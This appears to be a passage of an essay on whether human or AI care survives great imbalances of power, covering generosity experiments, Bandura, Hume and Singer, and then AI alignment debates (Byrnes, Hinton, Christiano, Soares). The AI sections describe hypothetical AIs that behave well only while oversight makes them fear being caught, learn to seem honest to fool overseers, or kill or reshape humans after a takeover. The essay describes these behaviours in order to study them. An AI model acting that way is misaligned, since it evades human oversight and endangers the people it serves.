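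### Fast and slow generosity

In a study published in 2012 by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, groups of four anonymous players each chose how much money to put into a common project that would benefit all of them. Players who had to decide quickly contributed more than players who had to wait before deciding. The researchers suggested that people cooperate on impulse because they learn in daily life that cooperation usually benefits them, and that when they reflect, they realize they can get away with keeping the money in an anonymous game.

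*Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 attempts to replicate the main comparison. Time pressure had raised contributions by 8.6 percentage points in the original data, but it lowered them by 0.37 points in the replications, which is effectively no change.

The new data also suggest how the original claim could have looked stronger than it was. About 66% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. Dropping everyone who broke the rules, as Rand's team had done, therefore leaves only quick responders in the time-pressure group but nearly everyone in the other group. The new studies showed a gap of more than 10 points when analysed this way. People who answer quickly may already be more cooperative, or may understand the game differently, so the gap could come from who was kept in the analysis rather than from time pressure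 making people more generous.

Other ways of encouraging intuition haven't produced good evidence for the theory either. Kvarven and Strømland (2020) analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, some of which kept people's minds busy or tired them out instead of hurrying them. They found a small overall effect of intuition on cooperation, but it depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason. That instruction may change what people think the experimenter wants. A meta-analysis by Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) found no overall effect of intuition on giving money away. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues found that intuition raised giving among women but not men, which they attribute to the stronger expectation that women will be altruistic.

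*Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* reports seven studies that compared each person's first choice with their choice after reflection. Participants first chose under time pressure while doing another task, then could reconsider for as long as they liked. Their final choices mostly matched their first ones. If people were selfish by impulse and generous on reflection, or the reverse, many should have changed their answers in the same direction.

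So a few more seconds of thought don't seem to make the average person kinder or more selfish, at least when the stakes are a few dollars. (Language models that write out their reasoning before playing such games may behave quite differently.) But anonymous games give people little to reason about, while Edwards and Himmler had whole systems of belief and years to apply them.

### Arguments that excuse harm

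Albert Bandura, the psychologist behind the 1975 shock experiment, studied the arguments people tend to use in such reasoning. He thought most people avoid cruelty partly because they would condemn themselves for it. In what he called moral disengagement, they keep their ordinary standards but find reasons why those standards don't apply to the case at hand.

Bandura listed eight kinds of argument that people use to excuse harming others. They can describe the act differently, by claiming it serves a higher purpose, giving it a milder name, or saying it is nothing compared with what other people do. They can shift responsibility to whoever gave the order, or spread it across a group so large that no member feels responsible. They can also play down the damage, deny that the victims are fully human, or blame the victims for bringing it on themselves.

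James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina who enslaved more than 300 people, used several of these in one speech in 1858. He told northern senators that every society needs a lower class to do its menial work. He said slavery was an improvement for Africans because they belonged to an inferior race, and he called the enslaved "happy, content, unaspiring". He argued that northern factory workers were slaves in all but name and were worse off, since their employers hired them by the day and didn't look after them. Hammond may well have believed it all. He had read widely and argued fluently, and each claim made it easier for a man in his position to think well of himself.

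Moral disengagement explains how someone can be tender at home and brutal at work without feeling like a hypocrite. It is harder to show that people's excuses cause their brutality. Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires, in which people who accept such excuses also tend to report more aggressive behavior. The excuses may have come before the aggression or after it. In Castano and Giner-Sorolla's study, people took up excuses after hearing about killings by their own group. The order may not matter much to the victims, since someone who invents an excuse after one cruel act can use it again for the next.

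### Hume's servant and Singer's escalator

David Hume thought reflection could also correct sympathy. In Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he traces morality to sympathy, a tendency to catch other people's feelings, and admits it is badly biased. People sympathize more with acquaintances than strangers, and more with their countrymen than foreigners. Yet they praise a virtue in China as much as the same virtue in England.

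Hume's explanation is that people learn to judge character from a "general" point of view. They set aside their own position and consider how someone affects the people around him. A man may feel more affection for his loyal servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman who conspired against Caesar, but he won't say the servant is the better person. He knows he would admire Brutus more if he had been equally close to both. Hume compares this to the way people know a distant object hasn't shrunk just because it looks smaller.

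Hume thought people make this correction because they have to talk to each other. If everyone praised and blamed according to their own affections, they would constantly contradict one another, and even themselves whenever their situation changed. But he thought people often succeed only in "correcting our language, where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable". Batson's supervisors are a good example, since they let empathy override their own view of what was fair.

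In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer makes the bolder claim that reasoning leads people to care about those outside their group. He accepts that human altruism began with care for relatives and for people who return favours. Humans then had to defend their conduct to others in their group, and since "it's good for me" doesn't persuade others, they offered reasons that a neutral member of the group could accept. This meant treating their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. Once people think this way, Singer argues, they can ask why their group's interests should matter more than an outsider's, and they will find no good answer. He compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it can't know how far it will take them. He thinks it leads to equal consideration for every being that can suffer, including animals.

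Singer's argument is weak at the step from neighbours to outsiders. A person can hold that everyone should put their own people first, and because this principle applies to all groups alike, consistency alone doesn't refute it. Singer also needs the premise that belonging to a group is morally irrelevant, like being left-handed, and many people reject that.

Singer's most famous argument tries to avoid this problem by starting from a case almost nobody disputes. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even if you ruin your clothes. Singer then says that distance makes no moral difference, so people ought to make similar sacrifices for children dying of poverty abroad. The example also discourages the response that Small's participants seemed to choose, because few people are willing to restore consistency by deciding that the drowning child doesn't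 matter.

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, including Singer, tested a version of this argument on 975 Americans in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). They added that evolution explains why people favour nearby victims, which is no reason to think the preference is right. Participants then said how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to an effective charity. Those who read nothing first pledged an average of $35.66, compared with $41.83 for those who read the argument and $45.51 for those who read an emotional appeal about a single child. The two appeals didn't differ significantly. Combining them worked no better than using one, but adding the argument didn't noticeably reduce the effect of the child's story.

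The evidence that the argument raised donations is fairly thin. The result passed a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but the 95% interval for the effect just includes zero. Still, people who read the argument reported almost exactly as much sympathy for poor children as people who read nothing. This supports Singer, because it suggests that if the argument did raise donations, it probably didn't do so by increasing sympathy.

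### Quakers and doctors of law

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote the earliest known protest against slavery in England's American colonies. They reminded their fellow Quakers of the rule to treat others as they would want to be treated, and asked how it could permit buying and selling people. This fits Singer's escalator almost exactly, since the readers already accepted the rule and had only to apply it to more people. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and referred it to higher meetings, and the yearly meeting set it aside. Philadelphia's Quakers didn't forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

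Quakers eventually accepted the argument, but by then it had been available for 88 years. During that time, campaigners such as John Woolman went from house to house to talk to Quaker slaveholders. Many Quakers had money invested in slavery, which seems a likelier reason for the delay than difficulty following the argument.

Concern can also shrink after it has widened. German Jews gained full legal equality across the German Empire in 1871 and lost it under the Nazis. Fifteen officials met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. Singer could reply that these men had abandoned impartial reasoning. That's fair, but it narrows his claim. Reasoning would then widen concern only among people who already accept impartiality, and getting people to accept it is much of the difficulty.

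Animals are another awkward case for him. Arguments for taking their suffering seriously have spread widely since Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and many countries have banned some of the worst farming practices. But world meat production has roughly tripled since then. This shows how little an argument can change when almost everyone would have to give something up and the victims can't take part in the debate. It doesn't show that people care less about animals than they did, because most of the increase comes from growth in population and income.

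### What decides the direction

Edwards and the Germantown Quakers were all devout Protestants who reasoned from religious premises about how others deserve to be treated. Edwards started from the infinite badness of offending God, and the Quakers from the rule about treating others as oneself. Their conclusions depended on those premises. The effect of trying to be consistent also depends on what a person is already committed to. Someone who insists on saving the child in the pond has to give distant children's claims the same weight to be consistent. Without that commitment, they could just as easily become consistent by caring as little about the nearby child as they do about distant ones.

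Interests influence which premises people choose and how hard they look for mistakes. Hammond had a plantation to protect, and people about to eat meat credit the animal with less of a mind. A conclusion that excuses the reasoner from a sacrifice is a warning sign, and a person who wants to be honest should check it again. This isn't a complete test, since some convenient conclusions are true, and Edwards gained nothing obvious from believing in the torments of the damned.

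It also matters whether anyone can object. Hume thought people take up the general point of view because others keep contradicting them, and Singer's escalator starts when people have to justify themselves to the rest of their group. Someone who hears no objections doesn't have to do either. In 1835, as a congressman, Hammond moved that the House of Representatives refuse even to receive certain petitions against slavery. The next year the House adopted a milder rule that set such petitions aside without debate, and it kept rules of this kind until 1844.

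Even a good answer has little effect on people who can safely ignore it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in his 1845 autobiography that northerners often took the singing of enslaved people as proof that they were happy, when in fact "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". Thirteen years later, Hammond still told the Senate that enslaved people, who couldn't vote him out of office, were content.

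An AI might start from better premises than Hammond did and have no plantation to protect. But if humans couldn't follow its reasoning, or if it had no need to listen to them, their objections might affect it as little as Douglass's affected Hammond. This could happen even if the AI never gained the ability to revise its own values.

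## Would an AI still care about humans once it no longer needed them?

Hammond could ignore the objections of enslaved people because they had no way of making him listen. Hume had already imagined a more extreme case in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He described creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they can never make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them. They would own nothing and have to hand over whatever people wanted. Their only protection would be human "compassion and kindness".

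Hume thought this because he believed justice exists only where it is useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck people may take whatever keeps them alive without asking who owns it. In ordinary life, people respect each other's property because they all gain from a system in which others do the same. Someone who can take anything from anyone at no risk doesn't need such a system. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the missing condition a rough equality of power. As Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment*, the creatures can still resent their inferior status, but they have no part in the conventions that create rights.

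Contracts, property law and constitutions would protect humans living beside a much stronger AI for as long as the AI gained something by respecting those institutions. After that, their protection would depend on whether the AI cared about them.

Hume's examples suggest that kindness may not last either. He says that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in this position, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", though by his theory the restraints of humanity should have remained. He is more hopeful about women. Men in many nations denied them all property and were strong enough to keep doing so, but Hume thought that women could usually win a share of men's rights through charm and persuasion. This is patronizing, but a weaker group does have some leverage if the stronger one wants something that it can't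 take by force. An AI that could do everything humans do might want very little from them that it couldn't take by force.

Hume may also have been wrong about what happens when justice stops being useful. People keep promises to the dead, who can't retaliate, and an AI that had learned to respect human rights might likewise keep respecting them. But that respect, like care, would then have to last after it stopped being useful.

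### What good behaviour can hide

Suppose an AI can do something that gains it 10 units of whatever it wants and harms a person by 8. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to that person's welfare, $p$ the chance it sees of being caught, and $F$ the penalty if it is. The AI refrains if

$$8w + pF > 10$$

With a penalty of 30, two AIs that care to different degrees would behave as follows:

| Care weight | Chance of being caught | Total | What the AI does |
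|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Refrains |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 4 + 0.3 = 4.3 | Acts |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 10.4 + 9 = 19.4 | Refrains |
| 1.3 | 0.01 | 10.4 + 0.3 = 10.7 | Refrains |

When the chance of being caught is 0.3, both AIs behave well and an observer could not tell them apart. Any weight above 0.125 would be enough, because most of the deterrence comes from the expected penalty. With no chance of being caught, the AI would need a weight above 1.25, which is ten times as much. Stricter oversight would hide the weight completely, because at a chance of 0.4 the expected penalty is 12 and even an AI that cared nothing for the person would leave them alone.

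A larger penalty could make up for a smaller chance of catching the AI. If that chance were 0.01, the less caring AI would refrain if the penalty exceeded 600. But someone has to be able to impose that penalty, and a sufficiently powerful AI could stop them.

Power can also increase what the AI stands to gain from hurting someone. If the same act gained it 50 units, even the AI with a weight of 1.3 would go ahead. It would care as much as before, and its earlier good behavior might never have depended on fear. So an AI can pass every test of whether it behaves well unobserved and still become dangerous when it has more to gain.

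### Would pride survive without an audience?

People also behave well in private because they would think less of themselves if they didn't. We can include this by adding a term $v$, for the self-respect the AI would lose, to the left side of the formula. With a weight of 0.5 and a 0.01 chance of being caught, the AI refrains if $v$ is above 5.7. But $v$ might shrink as the chance of being caught falls.

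Byrnes argues both sides of this question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), through a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist. The question matters to his plans because he thinks Sympathy Reward alone would be disastrous in a very powerful AI, which might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin to make them feel good. He hopes that Approval Reward would add respect for people's wishes and for social norms. But Approval Reward starts from other people's opinions, which a powerful AI could ignore or manipulate.

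The pessimist says people behave well largely because they want admiration and fear being found out. An AI that wanted admiration could brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which he can do because it could happen. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so that picture would make no sense to it. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, which is close to Hume's view of justice.

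The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. A cartoon character doesn't exist, so nobody can gain its approval by brainwashing it. A person who wants to be someone the character would admire has to behave in ways it would admire.

The pessimist thinks that this kind of pride needs regular reinforcement from real approval and embarrassment, and that people start to behave irrationally or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". Lee is a weak example because his government detained opponents without trial, and he still had to win elections and get along with much larger countries.

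The optimist's better argument comes from looking again at the fear of being caught lying. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. But he is happy to disagree with people publicly when he is sure he's right, even though he knows they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement would bother him more than being caught in such a lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that the embarrassment he imagines comes from failing to be either.

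Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically. This seems about right as a claim about what is possible, but the evidence for it is one man's account of his own motives, and he has spent his life among people who could catch him doing wrong. DeCelles's results on moral identity support Byrnes's conclusion a little, but they involved only a laboratory game and participants' memories of having power.

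### Fear of failure is not kindness

Byrnes warns against confusing pride with risk aversion. A ruthless AI that fears getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Others see risk aversion as a safety measure in its own right. A commenter on Byrnes's post recommends a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to train AIs to prefer a modest, certain reward to a gamble on taking over the world.

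Suppose, for example, that an AI values a payment of $500 at 0.9, control of the universe at 1, and a failed rebellion at 0. It then rebels only if it thinks its chance of success is above 90%. Such a payment could be very useful while humans can still defeat a rebellion, and it would work even on an AI that didn't care about them at all. But if the AI kept growing stronger, its estimated chance of success would eventually pass 90%, unless its designers made the payment still more attractive compared with winning.

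Byrnes has a different objection, which applies even before then. An AI that wants the certain $500 that much also has a reason to give advice that pleases people and earns the money, even if the advice won't protect them from the next dangerous AI.

### Two ways to become proud

If the right kind of pride doesn't arise automatically, designers need to know where it comes from. Byrnes describes two paths to pride, which he sees as ends of a spectrum. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" path, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He enjoys their approval when he talks about wine, later enjoys imagining it when they aren't there, and comes to think of himself as a connoisseur. On the "desire-first" path, Bob loves drinking wine, so he admires other people who love it. Since he is now one of the people he admires,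 he feels proud.

The person-first path looks easier to build into an AI, because designers could choose whose approval it wants. Suppose they choose a man called Hugh. Hugh may approve of the AI when it is honest, but he will also approve when it only seems honest. He expresses approval in both cases, so the AI will probably learn to want that expression of approval. Byrnes also expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how honest it seems. An AI like this would behave well around Hugh as long as it couldn't fool him.

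Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first path, and would start with a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. He thinks this is how he came to take pride in being honest and explaining things clearly, though he admits he may like the idea partly because it would make the AI resemble him. An advantage of this starting desire is that it doesn't depend on anyone else's power, since an agent that ruled the world would find confusion just as unpleasant.

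He is less certain about how the desire turns into pride in sharing the truth with others. He used to think this happens because people assume others enjoy the same things they do. A very intelligent AI would soon notice that this assumption is false, and might then lose the pride. He now suspects that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with each other in a way that doesn't require a false belief. If so, the pride is more likely to last in an AI that knows a lot, but he hasn't worked out the details.

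Even if this worked, an honest AI might not care about people. It could truthfully tell them that it was about to take their farmland. Byrnes suggests that pride in compassion could also begin with a desire, since everyone learns that it is good to have compassionate people around. But having them around is good mainly for people who sometimes need help. An AI might learn this while it was weak and keep the pride afterwards, or it might never need anyone's compassion and so never learn it. Pride in compassion would protect humans more directly than pride in honesty, but whether it develops depends more on the AI being vulnerable.

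Byrnes presents both a pessimist's and an optimist's view of the empathy-based scheme. The pessimist calls it a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it would remain stable under an unprecedented imbalance of power. The optimist thinks it may be a clumsy example of a simpler principle that nobody has found yet. No experiment supports either view.

### A kind person with unlimited power

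Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI risk, responds to the argument that almost any goal gives agents of similar strength a reason to be nice to each other, but that far fewer goals would make a vastly stronger agent nice. He asks the reader to imagine the kindest, wisest person they know becoming a superintelligence and the most powerful being in the world. He allows that evolution may have given everyone drives that would corrupt them in that position, so he supposes that the process removes those drives and leaves the person in a permanent state of love towards everybody. He thinks it is at least plausible that this person would stay nice.

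The thought experiment is hard to disagree with, but it assumes most of what is in doubt. The person starts out kind, loses whatever might corrupt them, and then gains permanent love for everyone. This counters the view that great power and kindness can never go together. It doesn't show that training would produce such a mind, and Sotala says he has no strong reason to expect that to happen automatically.

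Another objection is that even a loving person may care for others badly. For much of the twentieth century, American doctors commonly hid cancer diagnoses from their patients, and many thought this was kind. The practice changed partly because patients complained and courts began to require informed consent. If people learn how to care for others partly from those who push back, someone nobody can push back against may stop learning. A medieval lord with unlimited power and real love for his family might still make them miserable by arranging their lives according to medieval ideas.

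Sotala's idea of niceness partly meets this objection. He thinks a truly nice agent would try to give people what they want, while recognizing that they often want their preferences to keep developing. Such an agent would have a reason to ask people what they think and take their answers seriously, even if they couldn't force it to listen. But Sotala agrees that he would be scared of an AI trained to be nice if nobody could check whether it tried to change people's preferences once it became more powerful.

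### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sees a mother's care for her baby as a real example of care that survives a huge difference in power. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said companies should give AI systems "maternal instincts". He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he thinks a mother and her baby are the only case we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

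Hinton doesn't think humans can keep a superintelligence submissive, because it would find ways around whatever they tried. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) describes an interview in which he says that maternal instincts took a great deal of evolution to produce. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. In terms of the earlier formula, she has a high care weight, so she behaves well even when the expected penalty is zero.

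Geoffrey Hinton has said that it isn't clear how to technically build an AI that cares for people as a mother does, but that researchers urgently need to work on it (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). A year later he still thought AI systems lacked such care, and said their main concern at present was to achieve whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He was still recommending a mother over an obedient assistant in October 2026 (ABC Color, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*).

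Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who has long known Hinton, disagreed with him at the same conference. Egan quotes her saying that nobody should have to give up their dignity and that AI should preserve human agency. R&D World reports that she described AI as a tool. Her concern about dignity is reasonable even if Hinton's plan would work, because most adults don't want to be treated like babies. But calling AI a tool doesn't answer his question of what to do about a system that no longer behaves like one.

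Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI who now runs an alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AI than instil human values in it. This could work well while each side has something to offer. It is less clear why the relationship would last if the AI could do everything better alone, which is the situation Hinton worries about.

Maternal care in humans is also less dependable than the proposal suggests. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Most parents clearly have some drive to look after their babies, but it has limits. In nineteenth-century Europe, parents left very large numbers of infants at foundling homes, where many died. Many of these parents were desperately poor, so they may have cared about their children but been unable to support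 them. A rich and powerful AI might not face that pressure. But mothers care mainly about their own babies, so an AI would need some reason to treat humans as its own.

Byrnes doubts that AI designers need to copy love separately. He thinks companionate love has its own circuit in the brain, but that its engineering principles don't differ in any interesting way from those behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If he is right, Hinton's proposal mostly restates the aim, and finding a reward that produces it is still the difficult part.

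Hinton also says that social pressure, as well as instinct, leads mothers to look after their babies. A single AI that ruled the world would have no other mothers to disapprove of it. Zhao reports Hinton's answer that other AI mothers would have to control one that went rogue. This would restore, among the AIs, the rough equality of power that Hume thought justice needed. Humans could then benefit from rules they could not enforce, much as laws against cruelty protect dogs. This depends on most of the AIs caring about humans. If companies trained them all the same way, they might share the same flaw, and the others would not want to stop the rogue.

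### How little care would be enough?

The mothers in Hinton's analogy put their babies' needs ahead of many of their own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, thinks far less care might be enough to keep humans alive. In 2023 he began arguing about this with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

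In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no care for humans would have several reasons to get rid of them. It could use the materials and energy that keep them alive. Humans might also build another superintelligence, which could become a serious rival. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them forever. He answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Cows survive, he says, partly because nobody yet knows how to turn their parts into something more useful than a cow.

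Christiano doubts that the AI would be completely indifferent. In the earlier example, the AI needed a weight of at least 1.25 because it gained more from the act than the person lost. A superintelligence might gain almost nothing from killing everyone compared with what it could get from the rest of the universe, so a much smaller weight might be enough to stop it. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano estimates that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He thinks Soares's own view of how fast AI would develop implies a delay of only hours or days.

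An AI might need to care only slightly about humans to spare them. Let $k$ be the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up to spare humans, and let $c$ be the share that sparing them would use up. The AI spares them if $k > c$. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay from sparing them loses the AI one ten-billionth of its resources. An AI willing to give up a billionth would then spare humans, but one willing to give up only a trillionth would not. Christiano similarly thinks that humans needn't die if the AI's kindness is about a billionth, but that at a trillionth, the difference between keeping them alive and only storing a record of their brains might matter.

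Christiano thinks kindness at this level is fairly likely. Humans are the only very intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he estimates that they would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weak creatures, even though evolution was not directed at producing this behavior. AI systems learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and training rewards them for at least appearing kind. Such a tiny preference would also rarely stop an AI from doing well in training, so training would do little to remove it. Christiano accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its developers kept training it on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

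One example is weak evidence, as Christiano knows. Yudkowsky lists many features of human history that may have made people kind, such as trading favours and using empathy to understand each other, and concludes that a machine is very unlikely to develop the same kindness. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that if many different things can make a mind slightly kind, other minds will probably have some of them. His inference seems better for very small amounts of kindness, but we can't tell from it how kind an AI would be.

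He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because slight kindness would do little to protect humans in a war. In the comment on Soares's post, he notes that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win one. So humans might be in most danger from a slightly kind AI while they could still fight it or build a rival. Hume's creatures, by contrast, were too weak for anyone to fear. An AI might leave humans alone if it had nothing to fear from them and its kindness outweighed whatever it would give up by sparing them.

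Soares's main reply is that the amount of kindness matters less than its form. An AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. Or it might change people gradually, with their agreement at each step, into something they would have hated at the start. He also suspects that humans who met a young alien civilization wouldn't just give the aliens what they wanted, because they would be tempted to teach them the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise spend its billionth of resources on something that was close to helping humans but that it liked better.

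Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound stranger than it is. Normal people who tried to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated the help. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of what humans would want after long reflection to notice that they don't want to die. Soares partly agreed, and moved towards thinking that an AI with randomly formed values might keep humans around and change them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

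A 2024 summary of the debate, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, still described it as unresolved. Christiano has the stronger argument about survival, at least for an AI that is slightly kind and has no reason to fear humans. But this doesn't settle how such an AI would treat people. Soares asks whether an AI that wanted to satisfy people's preferences would let a baby grow up. A good mother wants her child to grow up and make its own choices, but an AI with a slight wish to please the humans it found might not want that for them.

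## Would care stay aimed at humans as an AI learns more?

A billionth of an AI's resources would protect humans only if the AI used it for humans. An AI that keeps learning will get better at telling itself apart from others, sort the world into new categories, and find new ways to get what it wants. Any of these changes could turn its care away from people, even if nobody tried to remove it.

Millidge thought more capable systems might have wider empathy, because they would recognize what different experiences have in common. He also acknowledged that they might draw finer distinctions. Byrnes thinks these distinctions would outweigh the similarities almost immediately.

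### Tofu and feta

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that empathy begins as a kind of mistake, when a reward model applies what it learned from the agent's own pain to someone else's. He argues that this should happen in any animal with a mammal-like brain. Rats, for example, won't pull a lever that gives them food if it also shocks another rat.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. The brain has to distinguish them to predict how each will taste, and it can then learn a separate value for each. It can also easily tell "me eating tofu" from "my friend Ahmed eating tofu", since only the first fills my stomach. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes thinks this spillover "doesn't even last five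 minutes, let alone a lifetime".

Byrnes can accept Millidge's point that storing every concept twice would be wasteful. He agrees that many of the same neurons probably respond to both meals, since both involve tofu. To tell the meals apart, the mind only needs some further signal of who is eating, and the reward model can learn to use it.

### An agent with two features

Suppose a very simple agent predicts how much reward an event will bring from two features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

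$$\text{prediction} = w_1 \times (\text{someone eats}) + w_2 \times (\text{it is me})$$

At first, the agent experiences only its own meals, each with a reward of 1. Both features are present every time, so these meals don't show which one predicts the reward. If both weights start at zero, ordinary learning raises each to 0.5. When the agent first sees Ahmed eat, it predicts a reward of 0.5, which is the empathy that Millidge describes.

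But no reward comes. After each such disappointment, the agent adjusts $w_1$ by its learning rate times the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, it keeps 90% of its prediction each time, so after 20 of Ahmed's meals the prediction is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.06$$

The agent now expects too little from its own meals (0.56), and eating again would raise both weights slightly. But if it keeps seeing both kinds of meal, the weights approach 0 and 1, which predict every case correctly.

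Suppose the reward function itself gives a reward of 0.4 when someone else enjoys a meal. The agent's prediction then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and stays there, because it matches the actual reward. The table shows the agent's prediction for Ahmed's meals in both cases, and in a third where the agent learns much more slowly.

| What the agent gets when Ahmed eats | Learning rate | At first | After 5 meals | After 20 | After 500 |
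|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| A reward of 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

More learning removes care that rests on a wrong prediction, but not care that the reward function rewards. An agent that learned from its mistakes faster would reach either result sooner.

### Mistakes that cost little

Marc Carauleanu, who worked on the self-other overlap experiments, suggested that a brain might not correct this mistake when little is at stake. Expecting to enjoy a friend's biscuit and getting nothing is a small disappointment, so an agent that tolerates risk might keep the expectation. He was unsure and had no model of how this would work. Byrnes asked him to trace the prediction step by step. Each time the friend eats and the agent gets no reward, the agent predicts less reward the next time, until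 it stops caring. Slow learning only delays this, as the table's middle row shows.

Carauleanu agreed that the brain probably has special mechanisms that prevent it from unlearning the overlap. This concedes most of Byrnes's point, because empathy that needs a special mechanism doesn't result from the ability to learn alone.

Byrnes accepts that some reflexes can persist when the stakes are low. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow to the stomach, it makes sense to tense up every time, because avoiding one injury is worth about 50 needless flinches. The brain should therefore correct needless flinches only weakly, which may be partly why adults still wince when they see someone else get punched. But wincing involves far less sacrifice than giving up something valuable to help a stranger.

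A commenter on Millidge's essay argued that once empathy changes what an agent does, learning should be more likely to remove it. An animal loses almost nothing by flinching at another's pain, but a rat that refuses food out of empathy goes hungry. If this is right, low stakes would preserve empathy mainly where it has little effect on behavior. People would most need an AI's care when helping them required it to give up a lot, but in those cases the error would be large, so learning would remove the empathy.

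Another possible defence is that kindness is rewarded, since in a close community one person's good fortune often leads to another's. Suppose Ahmed shares his food often enough that each of his meals brings the agent an average reward of 0.3. The agent's prediction of reward from Ahmed's meals then settles at 0.3, and further learning won't remove it while Ahmed keeps sharing. If he stops, the prediction falls to about 0.04 after 20 more meals. Byrnes compares this to his childhood, when driving a car was illegal and dangerous for him. He never came to feel that driving was bad in itself, and he started as soon as he was old enough.

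Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, thinks people internalize some useful rules as moral principles, so they don't start betraying each other whenever circumstances change. Byrnes replies that wearing comfortable shoes and marking one's place in a book are also useful, but nobody treats them as moral rules. He thinks people moralize mainly about behaviour that affects what others think of them, because they have an innate drive to follow norms and take pride in doing so. Barnett agrees that people internalize only some useful behaviour this way, and suspects they do it partly because it makes them easier to trust. An AI that learned to be kind while it needed humans might keep the habit, but on either account the usefulness of kindness would not be enough to turn the habit into a principle.

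The evidence from animals can't settle the dispute, since both sides expect rats to spare each other. They disagree about why adult rats haven't learned to stop. Millidge answers in the comments that people often do lose empathy with experience, and that when they don't, the brain has some way of turning the original signal into real reward or punishment. He calls default empathy a "natural hook" that designers could extend. He and Byrnes are fairly close on the practical question, because both expect designers would have to add something to make empathy last.

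### Generalizing before the reward arrives

Byrnes distinguishes generalization after the reward signal from generalization before it. In the first kind, an agent gets a reward in one situation and expects the same in a similar one, as when the simple agent first sees Ahmed eat. If the expectation is wrong, experience corrects it. In the second kind, the system that produces the reward contains a learned part that determines whether a new situation triggers the reward. If that part treats Ahmed as a person and his meal as a pleasure, the agent gets a real reward, so there is no error to correct.

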